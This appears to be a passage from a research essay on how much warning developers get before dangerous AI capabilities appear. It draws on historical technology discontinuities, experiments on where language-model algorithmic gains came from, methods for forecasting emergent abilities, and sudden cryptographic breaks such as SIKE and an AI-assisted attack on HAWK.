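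| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | New physical effect | A related material the year before |

All four jumps from new ideas had visible precursors in the technology that was about to take over, but nothing in the old record pointed to the jumps. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But the crossing was about 1,600 miles, and early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. By the time aeroplanes had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of steady improvement in their speed appeared in the crossing record all at once.

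Missiles followed the same pattern. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so by Grace's estimate it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in the earlier data flew at 288 knots. Grace argues that someone comparing rockets with aircraft could have predicted the jump in speed. Measuring a model's error rate on each step of a long task could give similar warning.

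The new physical effects came with less warning. Physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and a year later a similar one did so above 90 kelvin. For nuclear weapons, Grace lists several possible causes of the sudden advance, including the Manhattan Project's huge budget and the need for a critical mass of material. Another is that a bomb was already worth developing on an enormous scale by the time anyone understood that it was possible.

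Most of the larger builds happened because someone decided to spend more or sacrifice other qualities. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was inaccurate and fired a small shell, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible long before anyone wanted one. The closest parallel in AI would be a sudden increase in spending on one training run.

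In this small sample, new ideas came with more warning than larger builds did. But precursors are much easier to identify in hindsight. In 1903, no one could have been sure that aeroplanes would cross the Atlantic within sixteen years.

### Where the jumps occurred

AI Impacts also loosely separated "features" of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well it does its main job, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Of 16 features, 11 had at least one large discontinuity, counting discontinuities that were not robust. None of the six performance measures did. This supports Christiano's claim that jumps are rare in qualities people are working hard to improve, but a dangerous capability that arises as a by-product is more like a feature than like a product's main job.

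Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a developer whose model has just jumped in capability should also expect it to cross the next safety buffer sooner.

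### Chess and image recognition

Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another. The best program's rating rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, with one notable jump, of four years, in 2008.

Even that jump was partly an artefact, because the association moved some programs to faster computers at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program gained 120 points. Grace's earlier survey of algorithms found a long-run pace of about 50 points a year, so the new computers may explain about 2.4 of the four years. Roughly 1.6 years of the jump would then be due to software.

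The other case is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition for labelling pictures. The best entrant in 2010 mislabelled 28.2% of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and in 2011 every team still mislabelled at least 25%. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump equalled three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by the error rate itself, four years by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. All three estimates are based on a trend with only two earlier data points.

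AI Impacts therefore doesn't count AlexNet as a discontinuity. But the ten-year cutoff is far too high for assessing warning time. The worked example at the start used a buffer of nine months, and a three-year jump is four times as large. The survey was designed to find very large jumps, but a much smaller one could cause a developer to miss a dangerous capability.

### Sempere's sample

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so its results could not show how common they are among technologies in general. In 2020 Nuño Sempere, who had earlier investigated ship sizes for the project, tried to estimate this in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each one and judged for himself whether it showed a discontinuity.

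Sempere thought that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 discontinuities "big" (24% of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors. He then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

That guess can be checked against a reply from AI Impacts, which had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible big discontinuities and found that three passed its test. At that rate, about five of his twelve would pass, or 10% of the sample. The two methods roughly agree, though seven cases are too few to settle the matter.

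To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology with a big jump took to have its first one, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, which gives a rate of roughly 1% a year. Only about one technology in ten has a large, robust jump, so the rate for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year.

For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30% chance of such a jump at some point, and about 2% a year if AI is that kind of technology. He admitted that he had no principled method. One reason he gave was that the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. A commenter objected that GPT-3 had followed a known scaling trend, and that any jump would have come from spending.

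### Algorithms in practice and in theory

Ships and bridges are a distant comparison for machine learning. Algorithms are closer, and two surveys of them seem at first to disagree.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected performance records in logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to these gains as better hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve "on the scale of years". Go programs, for example, had improved by about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year for three decades.

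AlphaGo broke that trend a few years later. Averages can also hide jumps. In satisfiability competitions, programs improved by 5 to 15% a year overall, but the gains on particular problems varied widely. Scores on a capability test that averages over many tasks could likewise rise smoothly while one dangerous skill improved abruptly.

Grace warns that some of the data came from people who wanted to show off fast progress. She puts more trust in competitions, where the organisers choose the problems in advance.

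In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 "families" of algorithms, each made up of all the known methods for solving one problem exactly. They counted an improvement only if it changed how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of length n, the obvious method takes about n³ steps. A later method takes about n², which is a million times faster for a list of a million numbers. The best methods take about n steps, which is a million times faster again. For a list of that length, the total gain is a trillionfold, compared with a gain of about 30,000 times from hardware over 30 years, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024).

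About half of algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose running time grew much more slowly as problems got larger. Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the smooth progress of hardware.

The size of the problem makes a great difference:

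| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The two surveys disagree mainly because they measure different things. Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only if it changed how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, which leaves out small refinements. They also excluded approximate methods, which include nearly all of machine learning. Grace measured what programs could do in practice, where hundreds of small refinements add up. Language models have no exact answer to compute and improve through many refinements, so the smoother progress she found is probably the better guide to them. But AI systems also write and use exact algorithms, for which a single idea can make an infeasible calculation easy.

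### The base rate that survives

The most obvious problem with the AI Impacts figures is how the trends were selected. The group gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered between $50 and $500 for good ones. It found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of its trends and says this is at best an upper bound. Sempere's 8% is probably closer to the truth, though he worried that his own interest in discontinuities led him to see too many.

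The choice of measure is harder to correct for. Warships seem to have been growing along a curve that headed towards infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in power per unit of weight, but not clearly an advance in power per dollar. Penicillin caused no jump in deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. But a commenter on Sempere's post argued that a jump in any strategically important ability matters, so there are many chances for one. If twenty dangerous capabilities each had an independent 0.1% chance of a large jump per year, at least one would jump in about 2% of years.

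A jump in a record doesn't mean that the people closest to the work were surprised. The cable company, for example, had been trying to lay its cable since 1857. Another commenter on the post argued that, conversely, a trend that looks smooth to a few specialists may still catch everyone else unprepared, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. These surveys didn't measure whether specialists or outsiders were surprised.

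Estimates of the yearly rate agree fairly well. AI Impacts found about 0.1% per trend, the same as Sempere. Its data include thousands of uneventful ancient years, but these seem to lower the figure only modestly. The ten events caused 14 large, robust jumps across the trends, 11 of them after 1800. If all 38 trends had covered the two centuries since then, those 11 jumps would imply a rate of about 0.14% a year. The actual rate is somewhat higher because many trends covered less time. The algorithm families give a similar rate of 0.2 to 0.3% a year, if 14% of them were transformed over an average of 50 to 80 years.

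The share of progress that comes in jumps is more useful for estimating warning time than the yearly rate of jumps, because warning time depends on whether a system reaches the danger threshold gradually or passes it in a single step. In the AI Impacts data, about 14% of all progress came in large, robust jumps. Among trends that had at least one such jump, the share was 38%. If only 8% of technologies have such jumps, as Sempere estimated, the overall share falls to about 3%. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore a 3 to 14% chance that a given danger threshold lies inside a jump equal to a century or more of progress.

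The chance that it lies inside a jump of one to ten years must be added to that, but there is very little evidence for estimating this chance. Chess had one such jump in 34 years, which implies a chance of about 1.5% in any six months. But a single event is statistically compatible with anything from under 0.1% to about 16% a year, and the top of that range gives about 8% in six months. Even this is well below the 22.1% for large ideas in the worked illustration, which assumed one large idea every two years. However, chess programmers were trying to raise the number that the association measured, and the AI Impacts data suggest that jumps are more frequent in qualities nobody is trying to improve.

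## Experiments on where language-model gains came from

Chess gave only one example of a jump worth one to ten years of progress. Language models offer better evidence, because researchers can still train a model with the methods of 2012 or 2019 and measure how much each later idea adds.

### An average that hides the steps

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models is statistical and predates those experiments. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. Each result measured the model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next piece of a text. They fitted an equation relating loss to model size, the amount of training text and the date, and found that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence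 interval was 5 to 14 months. A conference version of the paper gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. (Later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023.) Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and found no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data. They estimate that physical computing power grew about a millionfold over the same years, so scaling contributed more than algorithms did.

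The equation also assumes that efficiency improves at a constant exponential rate. It would therefore produce a smooth trend whether the progress came from a thousand small ideas or three large ones, a difference that a forecast of warning time depends on. It also assumes that every developer was equally efficient at any given date. In his later essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that it might have inflated the growth rate by as much as nine times.

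Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from one idea, the Transformer, by adding a term for whether a model used it. They put the compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at their average rate.

### Removing one component at a time

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same loss.

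| Newer method | What it changes | Gain over the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation | Where the network rescales its internal signals | 1.87 |
| AdamW | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | The function that each unit applies to its input | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule | How the size of the adjustments shrinks during training | under 1.05 |

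The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the post-2017 changes predicts that training would be 3.55 times as efficient, but using all four together made it only 1.33 times as efficient as using none. Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer made training 7.9 times as efficient at this scale, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplication. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T, so replacing single parts exaggerates how much each one contributed.

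Together, the changes that help equally at every scale gave a gain of less than 10 times. A public contest also supports the view that gains come from many modest ideas. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by a member of the MIT team, reports a total gain of roughly 30 times, mostly from records that each beat the previous one by a small factor. This averages about 1.6 times a year since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. But the contestants achieved it within about two years, so many people looking for small ideas can find them quickly. Some of their tricks probably work only at that model size.

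### An advantage that grows with scale

Gains this small cannot add up to thousands. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some ideas help more as models grow. They trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million, and compared how fast loss fell as training compute C increased. Both kinds of network followed a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so the Transformers' loss fell faster.

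Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two, which is proportional to C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version, so later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

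Gundlach and colleagues identified one other idea whose benefit depends on scale, a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised spending most of any increase in computing power on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that model size and training text should grow in the same proportion, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching from the first rule to the second. By this formula, the gain is only 1.2 times for a training run of 10^20 FLOP (arithmetic operations), 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 times at 10^24 FLOP.

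Gundlach and colleagues use the second figure as the computing budget for 2023. Extrapolating everything to that budget gives the following account.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, sized by the 2020 rule | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | 0.95 | 12% |
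| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

Each share is the logarithm of a factor divided by the logarithm of the total gain, because the factors multiply and their logarithms add. The Transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains multiply to about 1,300, so their combined share is ln 1,300 / ln 3,360, or 88%. The remaining factor of 2.6 includes an estimate from other papers for mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word.

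These results are stronger evidence that progress comes from a few large ideas than the smooth trend from Ho and colleagues was. Computing power grew 4.1 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.1 times, so effective compute grew about 8.6 times a year. At that pace, each component in the first table is equivalent to at most three and a half months of progress. The Transformer's 77-fold advantage in 2017 is equivalent to two years, and the 7.2-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues to eleven months. Either gain would carry a system across the nine-month safety buffer in the worked illustration if a developer could have had all of it at once.

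### How far to trust the total

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI calls extrapolating that far heroic and points out that the way gains depend on scale could change at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent ideas still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale throughout that range, so the finding that a few ideas dominate is more robust than the estimate of 3,360 times.

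This result, though, depends on a fair test of the LSTM. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size. The law was visible with 64 combinations but accurate only with 256. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and kept most other settings fixed. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve the LSTM's scaling, which would shrink the Transformer's share.

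The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs seems to grow about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. According to the paper, the same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero. A fast historical rate therefore doesn't imply that anyone is still finding better methods.

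The constant twofold gain assumed for mixture-of-experts is probably too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with scale. If either study is right, even more of the progress came from ideas whose gains grow with scale.

A factor of about 6.5 in the gain estimated by Ho and colleagues remains unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and left out everything developers do after the main training run, including the methods behind reasoning models.

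### Better data or better methods

Data may be the largest omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and texts, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains.

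Those gains also overlap. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times.

The result conflicts less with the MIT experiments than it seems to. The Transformer dates from 2017, so the largest idea in Gundlach's account predates the period Patel and Han studied. For later years, both groups found only modest gains from better methods at small scale. Gundlach's team held the data fixed, so its shares exclude any gains from better text. Both results are consistent with one very large idea coming first, and better data then improving small models more than new methods did.

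This may not hold for large models. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less there, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think many new methods mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and a comparison of small models cannot measure that.

"Data" can refer to the amount of text, how often it is repeated, or its quality. According to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, so much of the later improvement came from using more text with less repetition. The essay estimates that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, gave a gain of only 2 to 4 times. It treats the case for data as stronger on specialised benchmarks, such as those for advanced mathematics.

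The case of specialised data matters most for dangerous capabilities. Patel and Han found that training on one collection gave much lower scores than training on the 2019 text, even though the collection added medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. They suggest that little of this added material helps with general multiple-choice questions. A model trained on it could therefore know more about a technical field while its general score falls. New data can improve a dangerous skill without a new algorithm or a larger training run, and a test of general ability may not detect the improvement.

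Changes in data may also come faster in future. Patel and Han quote Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much past work on data consisted of trying a new mixture and testing the resulting model, which automated researchers could do well. Beren Millidge (2025) had already argued, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that data accounted for most algorithmic progress, but he also saw new architectures and training methods starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024.

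### Ideas that need a large run

An idea that helps only at scale can lengthen warning time, because someone must first complete a large training run, which takes many chips and a lot of time. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes an openly announced run that took about a month. A month of notice would be too short for most of the responses discussed earlier, but a developer also has to acquire the chips before the run. Training compute is also a good guide to capability at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance among the best. Among weaker models, developers' private techniques and shared algorithmic progress mattered more.

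The gain also arrives gradually if the idea comes before the compute needed to benefit fully from it. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Much of its benefit would then appear as a steeper trend, which tests at regular intervals could track.

The compute can also come before the algorithm. If nobody had found the Transformer until 2023, the first developer to try it on a full-sized cluster would have seen an immediate gain of at least 352 times. Forethought makes a similar comparison for 2026, when even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times better than an LSTM. The later the discovery, the larger the jump, and a developer that already owns the chips needs only the time of the training run to achieve it.

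Forethought adds that such an idea gets easier to notice as computing power grows. So attempts to prevent its discovery while training runs keep growing would probably fail.

### Ideas that look modest in small tests

The same dependence on scale makes an important idea easy to overlook in a small test. A researcher who tested the Chinchilla rule at 10^20 FLOP would have seen a gain of about 1.2 times, no better than the gain from a new activation function. Other ideas may make small models worse. Ho and colleagues cite work in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that harms small models could still improve large ones.

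The position of normalisation layers, the first item in the table of components, was hard to settle for a related reason. The modern position helps most in deep networks, where experiments cost the most. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount that researchers proposed it in 2018, and that an influential study the next year found it better in most settings but worse than the old one for translation with plenty of data. Researchers settled the question only in 2020, nearly three years after the original Transformer, with the help of a theoretical analysis.

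Some ideas take far more computing power to find than others. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 ideas used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computing power used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Those for the Chinchilla rule took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2,600 times as much, because the researchers had to train models large enough for the effect to appear.

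About half of the 36 ideas would have been possible with the computing power used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, though some of these required brief tests on a large cluster. An outside observer watching chip use would have missed most of these discoveries.

Experiments on new ideas may be starting to require more compute. Among ideas whose experiments needed significant compute, the requirement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and extrapolating Barnett's trend gives a typical requirement of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. His figures understate the compute needed because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that an idea still helps in large models. They cover only the main training stage of open models, so they are weak evidence about later improvements that need less compute or about companies' secret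 methods.

The two effects benefit different people. Outsiders can see a large training run, but they can't infer from its size which methods the developer is using. Rules that require testing above a certain amount of compute would cover the run, but the amount of compute would understate the model's capabilities. The developer's researchers can learn more if they test a new idea at several scales and look at how its advantage changes.

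Lourie, Cho and colleagues showed that this can work with little compute. They repeated the comparison of normalisation-layer positions with models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, trying at least 128 combinations of settings at each size. The modern position performed better, and the experiments used only as much compute as a handful of training runs with a billion parameters each. But the result depended on how far they extended the curves. When they let each method have its own minimum loss, the old position appeared to win eventually, at sizes far beyond any they had tested. When they assumed a shared minimum, the modern position stayed ahead. Small tests are therefore much better at showing which method improves faster at nearby sizes than at predicting which will be better at a thousand times the scale.

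### Predicting abilities that small models lack

Even with an accurate forecast of loss, a developer doesn't know when a dangerous ability will appear. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their criterion for tasks that a model attempts after seeing a few examples, which is that performance stays at the level of random guessing up to a certain scale, then rises well above that level. If dangerous abilities behaved this way, a series of failed tests would give no warning.

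Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps might appear only because of the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that a score that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer can jump while the probability the model assigns to each piece of the answer improves smoothly. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of a task with many steps. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation, that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and at following instructions.

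Measuring the smooth quantity instead, such as the error rate per step, only partly solves the problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite later work in which better-chosen scores reduced the irregularities without eliminating them. The abrupt score may also be the one that matters, since someone attacking a computer network gains little from a nearly correct program. To use the smooth measure as a warning, a tester must know which value corresponds to success before any model has reached it.

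In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave existing models extra training on a task and found that the ability to do it appeared in weaker models than it would have otherwise. The more they trained the models on the task, the earlier the ability emerged. By tracking that shift, they could estimate when a future model would manage the task without extra training.

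Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead used a "ladder" of small models to predict a larger model's accuracy on a particular task. They first predicted the larger model's loss on the task from its size and training data, and then predicted its accuracy from that loss. The second step is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, also found that some abilities improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. They proposed training a neural network to predict these curves instead of assuming a formula.

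The best results so far come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Small models that score near zero on a hard test provide no trend to extend, so they made the test easier by degrees. In one version, a model sees part of a worked solution. In another, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word the smaller one writes. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help H, and more help acted much like a larger model. They could therefore fit a single S-shaped curve to both, in which accuracy depends on

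β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for the original test. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, this method predicted a 10^23 FLOP model's score on school-level maths problems to within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case the ordinary method predicted a score near 100% when the true score was 12%, so poor forecasts can cause false alarms as well as missed warnings.

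If compute grows 4.1 times a year, a thousandfold increase takes nearly five years. If forecasts like this worked for dangerous capabilities, they could give years of warning about progress from scaling. But van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried them on safety tests or on long tasks that an AI carries out by itself, and the models whose scores they forecast already existed. The method also requires worked solutions, which may be hard to produce for tasks beyond current models. The result at 10^23 FLOP relied on training several copies of most of the small models. With one copy of each, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

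More importantly for algorithmic ideas, the curve holds for only one way of building models. Five years of notice can disappear if a researcher finds a better method in the second year. The developer can train a new set of small models with that method and make a fresh forecast before the large run, at a small fraction of its cost. This is most likely to work if the new method changes the network's design, and may fail if it changes the training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same text, but warn that changing the text breaks this link.

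## Sudden advances in cryptography and mathematics

A new way to build language models has little effect until someone trains a large model with it, but a researcher who finds a better cryptographic attack can often run it the same day on an ordinary computer. Cryptography therefore shows how little warning there can be before a new idea takes effect, even without more computing power. Other cryptographic ideas were just as surprising but have gone decades without breaking anything.

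Modern cryptography relies on mathematical problems that seem very hard to solve. Cryptographers express the difficulty in bits, so a system with 128-bit security should take about 2^128 steps to break. Nobody has proved that a much faster attack on the main systems is impossible. People trust these systems because experts have tried for years to break them and failed, so one new idea that makes a much faster attack possible can end that trust.

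### Discrete logarithms in 2013

The discrete logarithm problem is to find the exponent x, given g and g^x. It is hard in many finite fields, number systems with a limited number of elements. Fields with 2^n or 3^n elements have "small characteristic". They allow fast arithmetic, and researchers had designed several encryption schemes around them.

Since 1984, the best attacks on these fields had taken a time of the form

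L(α) = exp(c (ln Q)^α (ln ln Q)^(1−α))

where Q is the number of elements, c is a constant and α was 1/3. If α is 1, the time grows exponentially with the length of Q, and if α is 0, it grows only polynomially. In February 2013 the French cryptographer Antoine Joux lowered α to 1/4. In June he and three colleagues, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé, published a "quasi-polynomial" method, which for large enough fields is faster than any positive α allows.

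The records rose just as abruptly. A core-hour is one processor core working for an hour.

| Date | Size of field, in bits | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 401 | |
| 2001 | 521 | |
| 2005 | 613 | |
| June 2012 | 923 | about 896,000 |
| 11 February 2013 | 1,778 | 220 |
| 19 February 2013 | 1,971 | 3,132 |
| 22 March 2013 | 4,080 | 14,100 |
| 11 April 2013 | 6,120 | 750 |
| 21 May 2013 | 6,168 | 550 |
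| January 2014 | 9,234 | about 400,000 |

Between 1992 and 2012 the record grew by about 26 bits a year. It then grew by 5,245 bits in eleven months, about 200 years of progress at the old rate. The May 2013 calculation handled a field almost seven times as long as the 2012 one in about 1/1,600 of the computing time, so hardware cannot explain the jump.

But the table exaggerates the advance, because the teams chose fields with a structure that suited the new methods. For fields of 2^n elements where n is prime, which lack that structure, the record rose from 613 bits in 2005 to 809 in April 2013. That was also 26 bits a year, and the researchers used the older method. Researchers first used the new ideas to set a record in these fields in October 2014, at 1,279 bits.

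The clearest precursor was a 1,175-bit record in a related kind of field, which Joux announced on 24 December 2012, seven weeks before the first of the 2013 records. He used a faster version of one step of the attack. Few people outside the specialty could have known what would follow, and even specialists underestimated it. In 2013 Gora Adj, Alfred Menezes and colleagues examined two curves that designers had thought offered 128-bit security. They suggested that the new methods did not affect the first curve and left the second with 94.6 bits. Early in 2014, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel estimated that the first curve had only about 59 bits of security, and they broke the second completely.

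Responding was easy because the weakened schemes existed mainly in research papers and experimental software. Designers could use fields of large characteristic, where the new attacks did not work.

### The break of SIKE

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. It grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. On 5 July 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, advanced it to the fourth round of a competition for new standards. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered its keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack took an hour on a laptop. Castryck and Decru later reduced this to about ten minutes.

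The 2022 attack on SIKE used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the method behind SIKE was proposed. Any mathematician who had connected the theorem to the method could have broken it from the start. The idea-to-capability lag was therefore 25 years if measured from the theorem, and close to zero if measured from the attack paper, which came with working code.

Researchers had also found partial attacks. In 2016 Steven Galbraith and colleagues showed how to recover a key if its owner kept reusing it without certain checks. In 2017 Christophe Petit broke some unusual variants of the method by exploiting extra information that its users had to publish, and in 2021 another team extended this to more variants. None of these attacks threatened SIKE at its proposed settings, but they showed where a full attack might come from. The 2022 attack exploited the same extra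 information.

The partial attacks gave only an ambiguous warning in the five years before the full break. Someone who distrusted the extra information in 2017 had good reason to choose another method, but nobody could calculate how far the partial attacks were from a full one, and many systems survive for decades after a partial attack. Within weeks of the break, other researchers extended it to every starting point for the calculation, so no quick repair was available.

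Responding again took little effort. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure, and NIST had not yet standardised it. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real web traffic in 2019, but only combined with an established method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed anyone's data.

### HAWK and an AI model

HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST competition, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model worked with one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

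The attack on HAWK had a precursor similar to SIKE's. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry could attack the scheme, but they had not established whether this was possible. The model found a way to do it, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key at the smallest size, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model recovered working keys for two public HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server.

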